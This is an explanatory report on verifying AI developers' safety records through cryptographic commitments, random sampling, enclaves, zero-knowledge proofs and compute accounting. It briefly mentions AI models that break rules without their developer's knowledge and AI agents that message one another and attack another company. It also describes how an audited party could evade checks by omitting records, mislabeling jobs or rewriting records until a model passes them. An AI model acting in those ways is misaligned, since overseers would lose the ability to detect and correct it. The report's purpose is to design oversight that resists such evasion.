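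Agreeing on inspection rates before the seed exists also prevents the auditor from later choosing to inspect less. An auditor who pays for each inspection and can decide each time whether to do it will inspect less once heavy penalties have made cheating rare, which makes cheating attractive again. In this game, a larger penalty lowers the inspection rate and leaves compliance unchanged. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which models one AI system solving tasks while another audits it, finds the same pattern and notes that game theorists call it the paradox of penalties. In *Inspection Games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) call an inspector who announces a strategy and sticks to it a leader.

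In these models, only the product of probability and penalty matters, so the cheapest design in theory would be a tiny sample with an enormous fine. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* shows that a firm setting the audit policy will tend toward this design if it bears none of the harm from false accusations, so the paper caps the penalty. Another reason to avoid this design in a safety audit is that a tiny sample would give the public almost no evidence about whether the developer's records are sound.

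False accusations also weaken deterrence directly. In a second version of the model by Avenhaus, the inspector sometimes accuses a party that has complied. Compliance is then worth less because it no longer protects a party from accusation, so deterrence requires the expected loss from cheating to exceed the expected loss from a false alarm. If the inspector can choose freely whether to inspect, full compliance is no longer stable. It becomes stable again if the inspector always inspects and credibly announces how many false alarms it will accept.

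### Are covert cheaters really cheaper to catch?

Cankaya, whose design for checking data centers relies on the covert-adversary argument, claims that covert cheaters cost far less to defend against than openly hostile ones. An open attacker can keep trying until it succeeds once, but a covert cheater has to stay hidden every time, so the defender can layer imperfect checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

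A commenter on Cankaya's draft doubts that this holds when AI agents do the inspecting. The agents would probably raise many false alarms, and a cheater could cite those to persuade the other side to ignore a real one. Another commenter adds that a cheater need not avoid the sample, because it could make its violations look like the usual errors and wait for the inspectors to get used to dismissing them.

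The objection is serious for a system that screens millions of workloads a day, but it seems weaker for an audit of 300 safety records a quarter. If examiners wrongly flag 1 percent of sound records, the hypothetical auditor has about three false alarms each quarter and can investigate each one. It loses this advantage if it accepts the developer's first explanation without investigating further.

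Layers of random checks are less useful against rare violations. A state that secretly trains a forbidden model has to hide a very large number of computations, and each one gives the auditor a chance to catch it. But a developer that approves one release against its own rules may have to hide only a single document, and only once. The layers then give the auditor little advantage unless one of them reliably covers approvals.

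Deterrence also works only on someone who knows about the violation and cares about the consequences. The misunderstanding that left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet was apparently not a calculated risk, so no fine would have deterred it. Another commenter on Cankaya's draft raises the case of an AI model that breaks the rules without its developer's knowledge. Such a model might not care whether anyone catches it later. An auditor can discover accidents and misbehaving models only by opening the records that show them, so the low detection rates for routine runs matter even if every manager fears the audit.

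## Checking that no record was left out

An auditor who opened all 12,000 of the hypothetical developer's committed records would learn nothing about a record the developer never committed. Suppose staff finished ten damning evaluation reports and deleted them before anyone hashed them. The auditor samples only committed records, so the sample cannot include any of the ten. If the deleted reports were the only bad ones, the detection probability is zero for every sample size.

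Better sampling gives a developer more reason to leave out a damaging record. Under the unequal sampling rates, a failing dangerous-capability report has a 25.9 percent chance of being sampled if the developer commits it and no chance if the developer leaves it out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rational cheater will choose the method least likely to be detected, so a set of checks is about as strong as its weakest check.

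Daily roots help a little because they force the developer to decide, on the evening staff finish a report, whether to suppress it, perhaps before anyone knows which release it would delay. If the developer commits the report that evening but later drops it from the quarterly tree, the auditor can catch the omission by checking whether random leaves from the daily trees are also in the quarterly one. But the cryptography doesn't force anyone to hash the report in the first place.

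### Tracing from outside evidence

Financial auditors have the same problem with debts that a company keeps off its books. A sample of the recorded debts can't include the missing ones, even if every debt in it is genuine. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, auditors should therefore select from a source that would include the missing items. Payments after the end of the period can reveal purchases that the company never recorded as debts, and shipping documents can reveal unrecorded sales. The auditor picks items from that source and looks for each one in the books.

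METR's check of OpenAI's transcripts against the agents' message board was a test of this kind. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a version for AI hardware. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in memory, and the developer would later have to show inspectors the details of the training run that produced each snapshot.

For safety records, the auditor could start from stored model versions. Suppose the invented developer has 400 of them, and its rules require at least one dangerous-capability report on each. Its 540 reports cover only 380 versions, because some versions have reports in several risk areas and 20 have none. The auditor draws versions at random and asks for a committed report on each. By the detection formula, tracing 55 of the 400 versions gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20 gaps.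 At 20 minutes each, that takes about 18 hours. If only five versions lacked a report, the auditor would need to trace 180 for the same chance, and if only one did, 380. At that point it makes more sense to have a program check all 400.

The developer has to commit to the list of versions before the seed exists, just as it does with the records. The rules also have to set a deadline for each report, because staff may legitimately wait until April to test a version saved on March 31.

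A gap in committed records is harder to cover up than one in an ordinary ledger. A company that cannot find an invoice may be able to produce a convincing one overnight, but the hypothetical developer cannot add a new report under an old root. A missing report may still have an innocent cause, such as a version that someone saved by accident and never ran. When auditors cannot examine an item, the PCAOB asks them to consider whether the reason casts doubt on management's honesty, and auditors should consider the same when a safety report is missing.

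### How independent the evidence is

Tracing works only if the developer has not removed the same item from both the source and the committed records. Developers can remove items from some sources much more easily than from others.

| Source | What the auditor would look for | Independence from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute scheduling logs | A record for every evaluation job | Low if the developer runs its own data center; moderate if a cloud company bills it for the hours |
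| Stored model versions | The required reports on each version | Low, because the developer can delete a version or leave it off the list |
| Public releases | An approval for each released model | High, but blind to models used only inside the company |
| Outside evaluators' invoices | A report for each test the developer paid for | Fairly high, though evaluators may want repeat business |
| Incident reports | The test runs and approvals connected with each incident | High if a victim or an authority wrote the report; low if the developer did |
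| Staff testimony | A record of work that an employee remembers doing | Varies with the employee's loyalty and fear of reprisal |

Scheduling logs cover the most tests, since almost any test of a large model needs chips and a scheduler assigns them. Engineers also rely on the logs for their own work, so falsifying them wholesale would be inconvenient. The job labels are the weak point. If a researcher labels a dangerous-capability test "debugging", the auditor will not expect a report on it. To catch this, the auditor could sample jobs not labeled as evaluations and look at the code they ran.

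Invoices are harder to suppress, because the evaluator and the bank have copies. Baker and colleagues list financial audits among their supplementary checks. They note that a company could forge the documents, but that forgery becomes harder if employees have a safe way to report it. Invoices would not reveal tests run by the developer's own staff, who presumably run most tests.

Employees may know about tests that left no other trace. Baker and colleagues suggest having a company send relevant employees to the inspectors' office at regular intervals, with visits of equal length so that nobody can tell who reported something. On a supervised computer, employees could read the company's declarations about their own work and say whether anything was missing. An auditor of safety records could ask twenty randomly chosen researchers to name a test they ran that quarter, then check that each test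 appears in the records.

How well this works depends on how many people were involved. According to Baker and colleagues, the papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors respectively, so a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. But a suppressed evaluation report may have had only three authors. If AI agents ran the test and wrote the report, perhaps no employee ever read it.

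### An escrow for nuclear declarations

Arms-control researchers have designed a commitment in which leaving something out means making a false statement. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) addresses a deadlock in which the United States wants a complete list of North Korea's nuclear and missile sites at the outset, but North Korea fears the list would serve as a target map if the talks collapsed. Under the proposal, North Korea would commit to the whole list at once and reveal the entries one by one as negotiations progressed.

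The idea grew out of a scheme for warhead inventories that Glaser and Philippe (2017) described in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*. A state would commit to the numbers, types and locations of its warheads and later reveal selected entries, which inspectors would compare with what they found at each site. This tests whether the entries are correct, but it gives inspectors no way to ask about a site they suspect was left out of the inventory.

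The 2019 design adds a map, a grid over North Korea with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, or roughly a mile, which gives 7 × 6 × 60², or 151,200 points. Each point has its own leaf in a Merkle tree. The two grid coordinates, written in binary, make an 18-digit string, and each digit determines whether the path down from the root goes left or right. The leaf commits to whether there is a site at that point and, if so, what it contains. Philippe and colleagues expect only 100 to 200 sites, so about 151,000 leaves would record that there is no site, and an outsider could not tell them apart from the others.

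The location of a leaf follows from the map, so an inspector can ask about a place without knowing what North Korea declared. If the United States believes it has spotted forbidden activity somewhere, it names the coordinates, and North Korea opens the leaf for those coordinates. If the leaf contains a declared site, both sides wait for a scheduled inspection to check the details. If it doesn't, inspectors have to establish through a special inspection that nothing forbidden is going on there. North Korea cannot add the site afterward or claim that it forgot to list it. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk of exposure would give North Korea a reason to make a complete declaration from the start.

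They also say that American confidence would grow faster if inspectors could pick sites at random, but that North Korea may prefer to choose the order itself and begin with sites that are already known or less sensitive. A random draw might reveal North Korea's most valuable site in the first week, before it had received anything in return. But if the state chooses the order, inspectors who find ten accurate entries learn little about the eleventh, because the state may have held back the entries it falsified. An AI developer might similarly offer to open its reports on retired models first.

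The tree is practical because 151,200 leaves are few enough to store. For larger maps, Philippe and colleagues point to other cryptographic structures that do not require the state to store data for every empty point. One is the zero-knowledge set, which can prove that an item is absent from a list without revealing the list.

### A leaf for every required evaluation

The same construction would suit evaluations that a developer's rules require. The grid would have model versions along one side and risk areas along the other, instead of a map. With 400 stored versions and three risk areas, the invented developer would need 1,200 leaves. It could put them in a second, smaller tree and publish its root in the same signed statement, without changing the 12,000 existing records. Each leaf would contain either the hash of a committed report or a signed statement that no report exists, with the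 reason and the name of the person who decided. The 540 reports would fill 540 leaves, and the other 660 would contain statements that no report exists.

If the developer built each leaf in layers, it could reveal whether a report exists without showing the report. The auditor could then use a short program to check all 1,200 leaves and find all 20 versions that had no report in any risk area. The remaining 600 blanks would belong to versions with a report in some other risk area, and the auditor could check whether the reasons for a random sample of these blanks are valid.

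Reserved leaves also help an auditor follow up on a tip. Suppose a former employee says that the developer tested whether version 212 would help with biological weapons and hid the result. The auditor asks for the leaf reserved for that version and risk area. If the leaf is blank, it would serve as a signed denial, which the auditor can compare with the employee's account, the scheduling logs and any invoices. Without a reserved leaf, the developer could say that it had never claimed its files were complete.

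A developer can avoid leaving a suspicious blank by filling the reserved leaf with a false report. But that report would then be a committed record, so the auditor might draw it and discover that it is false. Without a reserved leaf, the developer could have left the record out, and sampling would never have found the omission.

The comparison with the map fails here because the developer decides what counts as a model version and which versions to list, whereas North Korea cannot remove a valley from its territory. A model missing from the list has no leaves, not even blank ones. The rules would have to specify whether a copy saved in the middle of training, or a model with a small amount of extra training, counts as a version. The developer should add each version to the list on the day the version is created, so that the evening's root covers it. The auditor can then check the list against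 outside evidence, for example by confirming that it includes every publicly released model and that every large training job in the cloud company's logs led to a listed version.

Events that nobody foresaw have no leaf either. Before July 2026, a grid of required records at OpenAI would probably not have included a leaf for AI agents that message one another and attack another company. A partial remedy is to reserve a leaf for each testing team on each day, in which a named person reports anything unusual or states that nothing unusual happened. An employee who hid a known incident would then have to sign a false statement. This would not reveal an incident that nobody noticed, because the employee would sign the same statement in good faith.

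### What checks on undeclared computing could add

Leaving an entire model off the list is harder than omitting a report, because training a large model takes a lot of computing. Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared computing into accounting for everything that known data centers do and making sure that there are no hidden ones. To find hidden data centers, they suggest tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory until the chips are destroyed, supported by inspections and satellite images.

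The method for known data centers is compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how it could prove a negative. A developer shows that none of its declared workloads contributed to a forbidden training run, and that together they use up the full capacity of its data centers. No room is then left for anything else. In one version that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspector calculates

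```
chip-hours accounted for =
    declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)
```

where utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that useful work achieves. The trouble is that utilization can be anywhere from under 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work. Suppose the invented developer has 10,000 chips, which provide 21.6 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. If it achieves 40 percent utilization but persuades the auditor that the figure is 38, it can hide 1.08 million chip-hours. That is enough to run 1,000 chips for 45 days. To prevent this, the auditor could assume a high utilization, but a less efficient developer would then be unable to account for all its honest work.

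*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives another reason declared and actual use may differ. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that a developer declares as 10^25 operations may have involved 1.5 × 10^25.

Sensors outside the chips could narrow the uncertainty, since the developer does not control them, but power readings alone set only a weak limit on hidden work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate that in the worst case power readings cannot rule out hidden computing equal to 116 percent of a machine's declared capacity, and that extra restrictions, such as letting the inspector rerun the declared work, can reduce this to about 6 percent.

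Sensors do better at recognizing the kind of work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to a chip's power supply and fitted a detection program using only recordings of permitted work. The program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use of a model, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test covered only one chip running a small model, and the operator did not adapt to the program.

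Kimpson also found that the detector, like an audit of safety records, depends on a complete reference. The detector missed all 188 episodes, with no sign of a fault, when the recordings it learned from lacked idle time but those used to set its alarm threshold included it. Testing it on known training exposed the fault, because it flagged only 0.17 percent. An auditor of safety records could run a similar check by watching a few evaluations, without saying which, and asking for their records months later.

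Network taps that hash traffic automatically would prevent the developer from choosing what to commit. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing them at the boundary of a data center. They calculate that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator that misreports 0.1 percent of the traffic. That traffic could include a model's answers to customers, so a safety auditor could pick an answer at random, ask which version of the model produced it, and look for that version's release approval. Nobody has yet built or tested the taps, and they would miss work whose results never leave the data center.

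None of these methods would find a single missing evaluation report. Baker and colleagues limit their study to thousands of chips running for months, while an evaluation might use eight chips for ten hours. The 1.08 million chip-hours in the example above could hide 13,500 such tests, more than all the routine runs the invented developer commits in a quarter. An evaluation would also probably look like ordinary use to a current probe, because both involve a model answering questions. Compute checks are better suited to testing whether the list of model versions is complete. Auditors can then use reserved leaves, invoices and information from staff to look for reports missing for each listed version. Interviews and whistleblower programs need the least preparation of the approaches Baker and colleagues review, while the technical ones still need substantial research before anyone could rely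 on them.

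## Opening records without exposing confidential contents

When the hypothetical developer opens 300 of its 12,000 records, the auditor also receives hashes of unopened records, because each inclusion proof starts with the hash of a neighboring record. Only the salts stop the auditor from guessing what those neighbors contain and checking the guesses against the hashes. Long documents need salts as much as short forms do. If a standard report varies only in its score and date, 1,000 possible scores and 90 possible dates give 90,000 versions. Without salts, a computer that calculates ten million hashes a second would try them all in about a hundredth of a second.

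A salt has to be too long to guess, and every record needs its own. *SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones et al., 2011), a design for election audits, recommends at least 128 bits. At the same speed, trying every 128-bit salt against a single guess at the text would take about 10^24 years. If the developer used one salt for the whole quarter, opening the first record would reveal it, and the auditor could start guessing the text of all the others.

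### How much a random sample exposes

Salts do not protect the contents of the 300 records that the developer opens. The auditor sees only 2.5 percent of the file, but a random draw is as likely to include any given sensitive record as any given failing one. The detection formula therefore also gives the chance of exposing a sensitive record, if the number of sensitive records replaces the number of failing ones.

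Suppose 20 of the invented developer's records describe an unreleased training method. Opening 300 records at random has about a 40 percent chance of exposing at least one of them. If 120 records describe the method, the chance is 95.3 percent, the same as the chance of catching at least one failing record if 120 fail.

Sampling important records more heavily can make exposure more likely. If the 20 sensitive records are all dangerous-capability reports, and the auditor opens 140 of the 540 such reports, the auditor has an over 99 percent chance of seeing at least one sensitive record and will see about five on average. The developer can't exclude sensitive records from the draw, because it could then keep any failing record out of the audit by adding a trade secret to it. The developer therefore has to protect confidentiality mainly through how it opens the sampled records.

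| Method | What the auditor learns | Whom the developer must trust | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening selected fields | The exact contents of those fields | The auditor, with those fields | The developer, about what the closed fields say |
| Reading on the developer's premises | The full text | The examiners, not to repeat what they remember | Nobody, if examiners check the hash on their own equipment |
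| Examination in an enclave | The output of an agreed program | The chip maker, the host of the machine and the program | The same |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a precise statement about the record is true | The proof software | The proof software |

### Opening one field at a time

Instead of hashing a record as a single text, the developer can hash each field with its own salt and then hash the results together:

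```
field hash  = H(field salt, field name, value)
salted hash = H(salt, field hash 1, field hash 2, …)
```

The rest of the tree stays the same. To open only the score in an evaluation report, the developer gives the auditor the score and its salt, the record's salt, and the hashes of the other fields. The auditor can check the score against the root and learns nothing about the other fields except how many there are. SD-JWT, an internet standard for digital credentials, uses the same technique to let people prove one fact from a digital ID without showing the rest. If each record had 12 fields, the field salts for the whole quarter would total about 4.6 megabytes.

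Including the field's name in the hash stops the developer from presenting a practice run's score as the final score. The auditor, rather than the developer, must choose which fields to open, and the recording rules must define what belongs in each. Otherwise the developer could put every damaging detail in a "notes" field that nobody asks to open.

### How election audits protect the secrecy of ballots

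Election officials want the public to be able to check a count against individual ballots without learning how anyone voted. Leaving names off the ballots does not guarantee secrecy. Benaloh and colleagues cite a sample ballot from Tulsa, Oklahoma, with 18 contests and more than 589,000 possible combinations of votes. If officials published every complete ballot, someone buying votes could tell a voter to mark an unusual combination in the minor contests and then look for that combination.

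SOBA therefore splits the electronic record of each ballot by contest. Officials publish a shuffled list for each contest. Each line shows a vote and a salted hash of the ballot's number. Anyone can add up the votes, but nobody can tell which lines came from the same ballot. Auditors then draw ballots at random, and officials reveal the salts that link each one to its line in every list. Observers compare the paper ballot with the published votes. If the sample does not support the announced result strongly enough, the audit expands and may end in a full hand count, which can expose every ballot. Voters lose very little secrecy when the count is accurate and the margin is comfortable.

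The hypothetical developer could also use shuffled lists, publishing the outcomes of its 540 dangerous-capability reports in random order, each with a salted hash of the report's record number. The public could then count the failed tests without learning which models had failed them, and the auditor could check the list against the sampled reports.

Nolan and colleagues consider SOBA too complex to use easily. They have a more basic objection to VAULT, a 2019 scheme that protects the committed votes with a form of encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data. Officials must turn the marks on paper into commitments, and voters cannot check that nobody changed their votes before that step. The public must also trust the officials to sample honestly.

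One election design lets anyone check vote totals without opening individual votes. Officials print encrypted votes on the ballots in advance, and they choose the random numbers that hide the votes so that those numbers cancel out across a batch. Anyone can then compute the batch's total from the published data, but only if every ballot in the batch is included. With half a percent of ballots missing, a batch of 100 is complete about 61 percent of the time and a batch of 200 only 37 percent. Totals would be less useful for safety records, where one reckless approval matters more than the average.

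The objection about turning paper records into commitments also applies to safety records. Someone has to fill in the key fields of an evaluation report from its full text, and the developer could commit a result field that reads "passed" for a report that describes a failure. The auditor can discover this only by reading some reports in full.

### A layered audit

As a compromise, a developer can reveal a little about many records and everything about a few, much as North Korea would reveal its declarations in layers under a proposed nuclear escrow. The hypothetical developer shows the auditor the metadata of all 300 sampled records, such as dates, model versions and signatories. It also opens the key fields of the first 60 drawn, such as pass marks, results and conditions, and the full text of the first 10. The seed determines the order, so neither side can choose which records the auditor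 reads more closely.

| Layer | Records opened | Chance of finding a failing record if 1% fail and only this layer shows it | Chance of exposing at least one of 20 secrets that appear only in this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 300 | 95% | 40% |
| Key fields | 60 | 45% | 10% |
| Full text | 10 | 10% | 1.7% |

Opening 10 full texts instead of 300 cuts the chance of exposing any of the 20 secrets from 40 to 1.7 percent, but it also cuts the chance of finding a breach that only the full text shows from 95 to 10 percent. Layers cannot avoid this trade-off when the same paragraph contains both the secret and the evidence. They work best when the two are in different places, so the recording rules should require as much evidence as possible to be in fields that reveal little, such as a pass mark and a score, which usually reveal much less than the test questions.

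The auditor can catch some of the breaches it would otherwise miss by opening the rest of any record that looks odd. Suppose half of the breaches that the auditor can prove only from the full text also leave a trace in the metadata, such as a test that stopped early. If the auditor reads the full text whenever it sees such a trace, its chance of finding at least one breach rises from 10 percent to about 79 percent. The rules should list in advance what counts as odd, because otherwise an auditor could use this power to read confidential text out of curiosity.

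Ten full texts are also weak evidence that the key fields are accurate. Even if all ten agree with their key fields, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 26 percent of the records have misleading key fields. Ten records drawn from the whole file also have only a 5 percent chance of including any of the 60 approvals. The auditor should therefore set the layers separately for each stratum and still read every approval in full.

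### Reading on the developer's premises

The developer can let examiners read full texts in its own offices and take away only their findings, which avoids the risk of sending files to an outside organization. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) lists security and confidentiality risks among the main challenges in giving outside evaluators deeper access to models. The Illinois act allows developers to insist on this arrangement, and METR's investigators spent six days working at OpenAI.

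However, the text on the developer's screen may differ from the text that was hashed. Examiners should bring their own offline computer, load the record and its salts onto it, check them against the root, and read the text there. The developer can keep the computer's storage drive afterward so that no copy leaves the building.

Examiners will still remember what they read, even if a contract forbids them to use it. Someone who has studied an unreleased training method might work for a competitor two years later. Specialists who examine the most dangerous biological reports may also need security clearance. Both concerns are easier to manage if examiners read ten full texts rather than 300.

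Some secrets can be learned only by reading many documents together. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, wants outsiders to examine models at intermediate stages of training, which would require raw records of the models' reasoning in bulk. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Apollo sees such access as a diffuse risk to intellectual property and would contain it by using machines that the developer controls and limiting how fast data can leave them. A developer could use the same arrangement for an auditor's AI agents.

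### Examination in an enclave

An enclave is a hardware-protected computing environment that runs agreed code on data its operator cannot read. The developer could submit a record, the auditor could submit a program to examine it, and the enclave would output only the program's verdict.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes how both sides can check an enclave before sending it data. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The chip uses this key to sign a hash of all the software running in the enclave. It also creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts, so the company hosting the machine cannot read the enclave's memory. Before sending any data, each side checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. Both sides must also be able to rebuild the software from its source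 code and get the same hash, because the hash alone shows only that the enclave is running some fixed program, not what that program does.

The protection fails if the chip's secrets leak or if the chip maker and the host collude against the users. Tampering with the hardware is another danger. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by noze, points out that NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats its H100 chip's enclave protects against. A developer that hosted the machine itself would have the best opportunity for such an attack.

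*Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype for testing AI models in enclaves when the developer and the auditor do not trust each other. To examine a committed record, a program in the enclave would first have to recompute the path from the record to the published root, to prove that its verdict applied to the committed text. It could then run the auditor's checks or have a language model read the record. The developer would never see the checks, so it could not tailor its records to pass them.

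The output needs strict limits, because a malicious program could leak confidential text disguised as findings. If the program may output only "pass" or "flag" for each of the 300 records, it can reveal at most 300 bits, or about 38 bytes. People would still have to read the flagged records, but if the program wrongly flagged 1 percent of sound records, they would read about three false alarms plus any real failures it caught, instead of all 300 records.

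### The August 2026 pilot

The most advanced use of an enclave for AI auditing so far protected test questions and a model, not safety records. An evaluator who sends test questions through a developer's ordinary interface reveals them to the developer, which might then train on them, even by accident. A developer that hands over its model instead risks having it stolen. In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), Google DeepMind and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, reported on a test that avoided both risks. Trask and colleagues believe it was the first test to keep a developer's frontier-class model secret from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions secret from the developer.

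AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, with questions about hazards such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. The design has these steps:

1. One side starts an enclave on a cloud computer. This gives it the power to turn the enclave off, but no other privileges.
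2. Both sides ask the enclave for the signed hash of its software and check it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides can exchange mock versions of the model and the test.
4. Each side uploads its code and confidential material. Both programs may contain trade secrets, so each side can redact parts of its code. A tool confirms that the redacted parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data over a network.
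5. Both sides approve the code, the enclave runs it, and the result goes to whichever side they agreed on beforehand.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that AVERI could not see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and that Google could not see the questions. Google could not see the answers either, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, but *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* notes that nobody published a safety score. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried an earlier version using only public material: the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

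Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5 percent, a figure they took from measurements NVIDIA published in 2023, not from the pilot. They found that the main bottleneck was the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code.

They also admit several gaps. Rebuilding the Gemini software from open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of the code or confirm that the software used only approved functions. Outsiders cannot reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services both signed and verified the report on what software was running.

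Google also owned the model and hosted the machine, so AVERI relied partly on Google for protection from Google. An audit of safety records should use a machine hosted by a company independent of the developer, and the auditor should verify the signed hash without the host's help. The pilot ran on a single chip, and Trask and colleagues expect that testing the largest models will require clusters of chips. This is less of an obstacle for a record audit, which could use a small language model to read the records.

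### Zero-knowledge proofs about a committed record

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can show that a committed record satisfies a precise rule without opening the record. For example, the developer could prove that a score meets the pass mark, or that an approval is dated before the release. Because the proof reveals nothing else, the developer could prove that all 12,000 records satisfy such rules, and the auditor would not need to sample records to check them.

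Much of the work is recomputing hashes inside the proof. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that part of this work takes 2.8 microseconds for each step of a modern hash function. If every record were 4 kilobytes long, the whole file would need about 800,000 steps, which would take a little over two seconds. The rest of the proof, including the part that hides the contents, would take additional time.

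Judging whether managers had good reasons to release a model takes more than applying a precise rule. The closest a proof can come is to show that a particular language model, given the hidden record and a fixed question, output "no breach". zkLLM, a 2024 system for proofs about language models, needed 803 seconds of GPU time per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, so 300 proofs would take 67 hours. Newer systems are much faster.

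| System | What it proved | Time on one GPU | Does it hide the contents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | A 13-billion-parameter model | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | A 32-billion-parameter model reading 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds, at a cost of about 6 cents | No |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | A 400-billion-parameter model that uses 16 billion for each token, reading 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds, when proving 24 texts together | Yes |
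| FlashProve-Next (November 2026) | Random parts of a computation by a 0.6-billion-parameter model | 450 seconds | Designed to, but part of the argument that it does is unfinished |

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way for users to check that a reply came from the model a provider had committed to. By default, each proof covers a single token of output (a word or part of a word), which would be enough for a one-word verdict. Reading 300 records of up to 1,024 tokens each would take about 46 minutes on one chip, and reading all 12,000 would take about 31 hours. But a forty-page report might contain 25,000 tokens, more than the 16,384 in Solberg's longest test and far more than FlashProve's 1,024.

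These proofs still take far longer than the computation itself. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what a fast commercial setup needs to read the same text. Solberg gives a ratio of 41 to 50 for Sable, measured against Sable's own software for running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method, which commits to a model's intermediate calculations in 5.8 milliseconds and opens a few of them. In the same tests, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model. However, the faster method would not keep a safety record confidential, because it reveals the calculations and weights that it opens.

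Song's system also checks only random parts of the computation, but does so inside a zero-knowledge proof. Its default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the computation, which is too lenient when the auditor cares about a single verdict. Lowering that limit to a tenth raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work by 6.6.

Song objects that systems such as FlashProve prove the computations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, while providers serve a different version. This matters less in an audit, because the two sides can agree to use the whole-number version as their examiner.

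A more serious problem is that the developer has to produce the proof itself, since nobody else may see the record. It therefore knows which model will read its records and what the question will be, and it could rewrite a bad record until the model answered "no breach". The auditor can prevent this by announcing the question only after the developer has published the root and changing the question every quarter. An enclave can keep the question secret altogether, but then both sides have to trust the chip maker. With either method, the model may still be wrong about the record.

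### Redaction requests

The developer will sometimes want to withhold a field that the auditor has asked for, such as a laboratory procedure in a report on biological weapons. If the developer can redact freely once it knows the sample, the audit is worthless, because it can hide the failing records. Suppose the rules let it redact 15 of the 300 opened records (5 percent) without giving a reason. If 1 percent of all records fail, the sample will contain about three failures, and the developer could redact them all.

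The two sides should agree on acceptable grounds for redaction before the sampling seed exists, and the developer should mark sensitive fields when it commits the record. No ground should cover the fields that decide whether a record passes, such as the result, the pass mark and the names of the reports behind an approval. If each field is hashed separately, the developer can withhold a field's value and salt but leave its hash in place, so the auditor can see exactly which field is missing. If the developer instead blacked out a paragraph in a scanned document, the auditor would have to trust the developer's account of what was underneath.

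Someone still has to check that a redacted field contains what the developer claims. A neutral reader accepted by both sides could read each redacted field on the developer's premises and check it against its hash, so the developer could not substitute a harmless text. Fifteen fields are few enough for the reader to check all of them. If the reader rejects the developer's reason for redacting a field, the developer has to open it, and a refusal counts as a failure. The audit report should state how many fields the developer redacted and why.

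### Personal data

Safety records contain the names of employees, and transcripts of tests may contain personal details about users. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to limit the personal data they hold to what they need, but an audit requires the developer to keep its records for years. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), a design still in development for logging the actions of AI agents, proposes putting hashes of sensitive values in the log instead of the values themselves. The operator can then disclose a value later without storing personal data in bulk in the log, but it still has to keep the value somewhere, because the hash can't be opened without it.

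Hashing each field separately also lets the developer delete someone's data on request. The developer destroys the value and its salt, leaving a hash that nobody can use to test guesses, and can still open the rest of the record. A dishonest developer might use such requests as a pretext for destroying evidence. The rules could limit deletions to fields the developer marked as personal when it committed the record, and require a signed notice of each deletion in that evening's root. A notice that appeared after the auditor had drawn the record would then be an obvious warning sign.

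Auditors seldom need names, but they may need to know whether the person who ran a test also approved the release. Separately salted names hide this, because the same name gives an unrelated hash each time. The developer could instead use staff numbers in the records and commit a separate table that links the numbers to names. It would open a table entry only if the auditor needed to interview the person named in it.

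### Exposure that builds up over several audits

A small risk of exposure in one audit adds up when the audit is repeated every quarter. If the hypothetical developer produces 20 new sensitive records each quarter and opens every sampled record in full, the chance that the auditor sees at least one sensitive record rises from 40 percent in one quarter to 87 percent over a year. The layered audit keeps the yearly chance to about 6 percent for secrets that appear only in the full text. But the auditor would still collect the metadata of 1,200 records a year, and a competitor might be able to infer how fast the developer was working from the dates and model versions alone.

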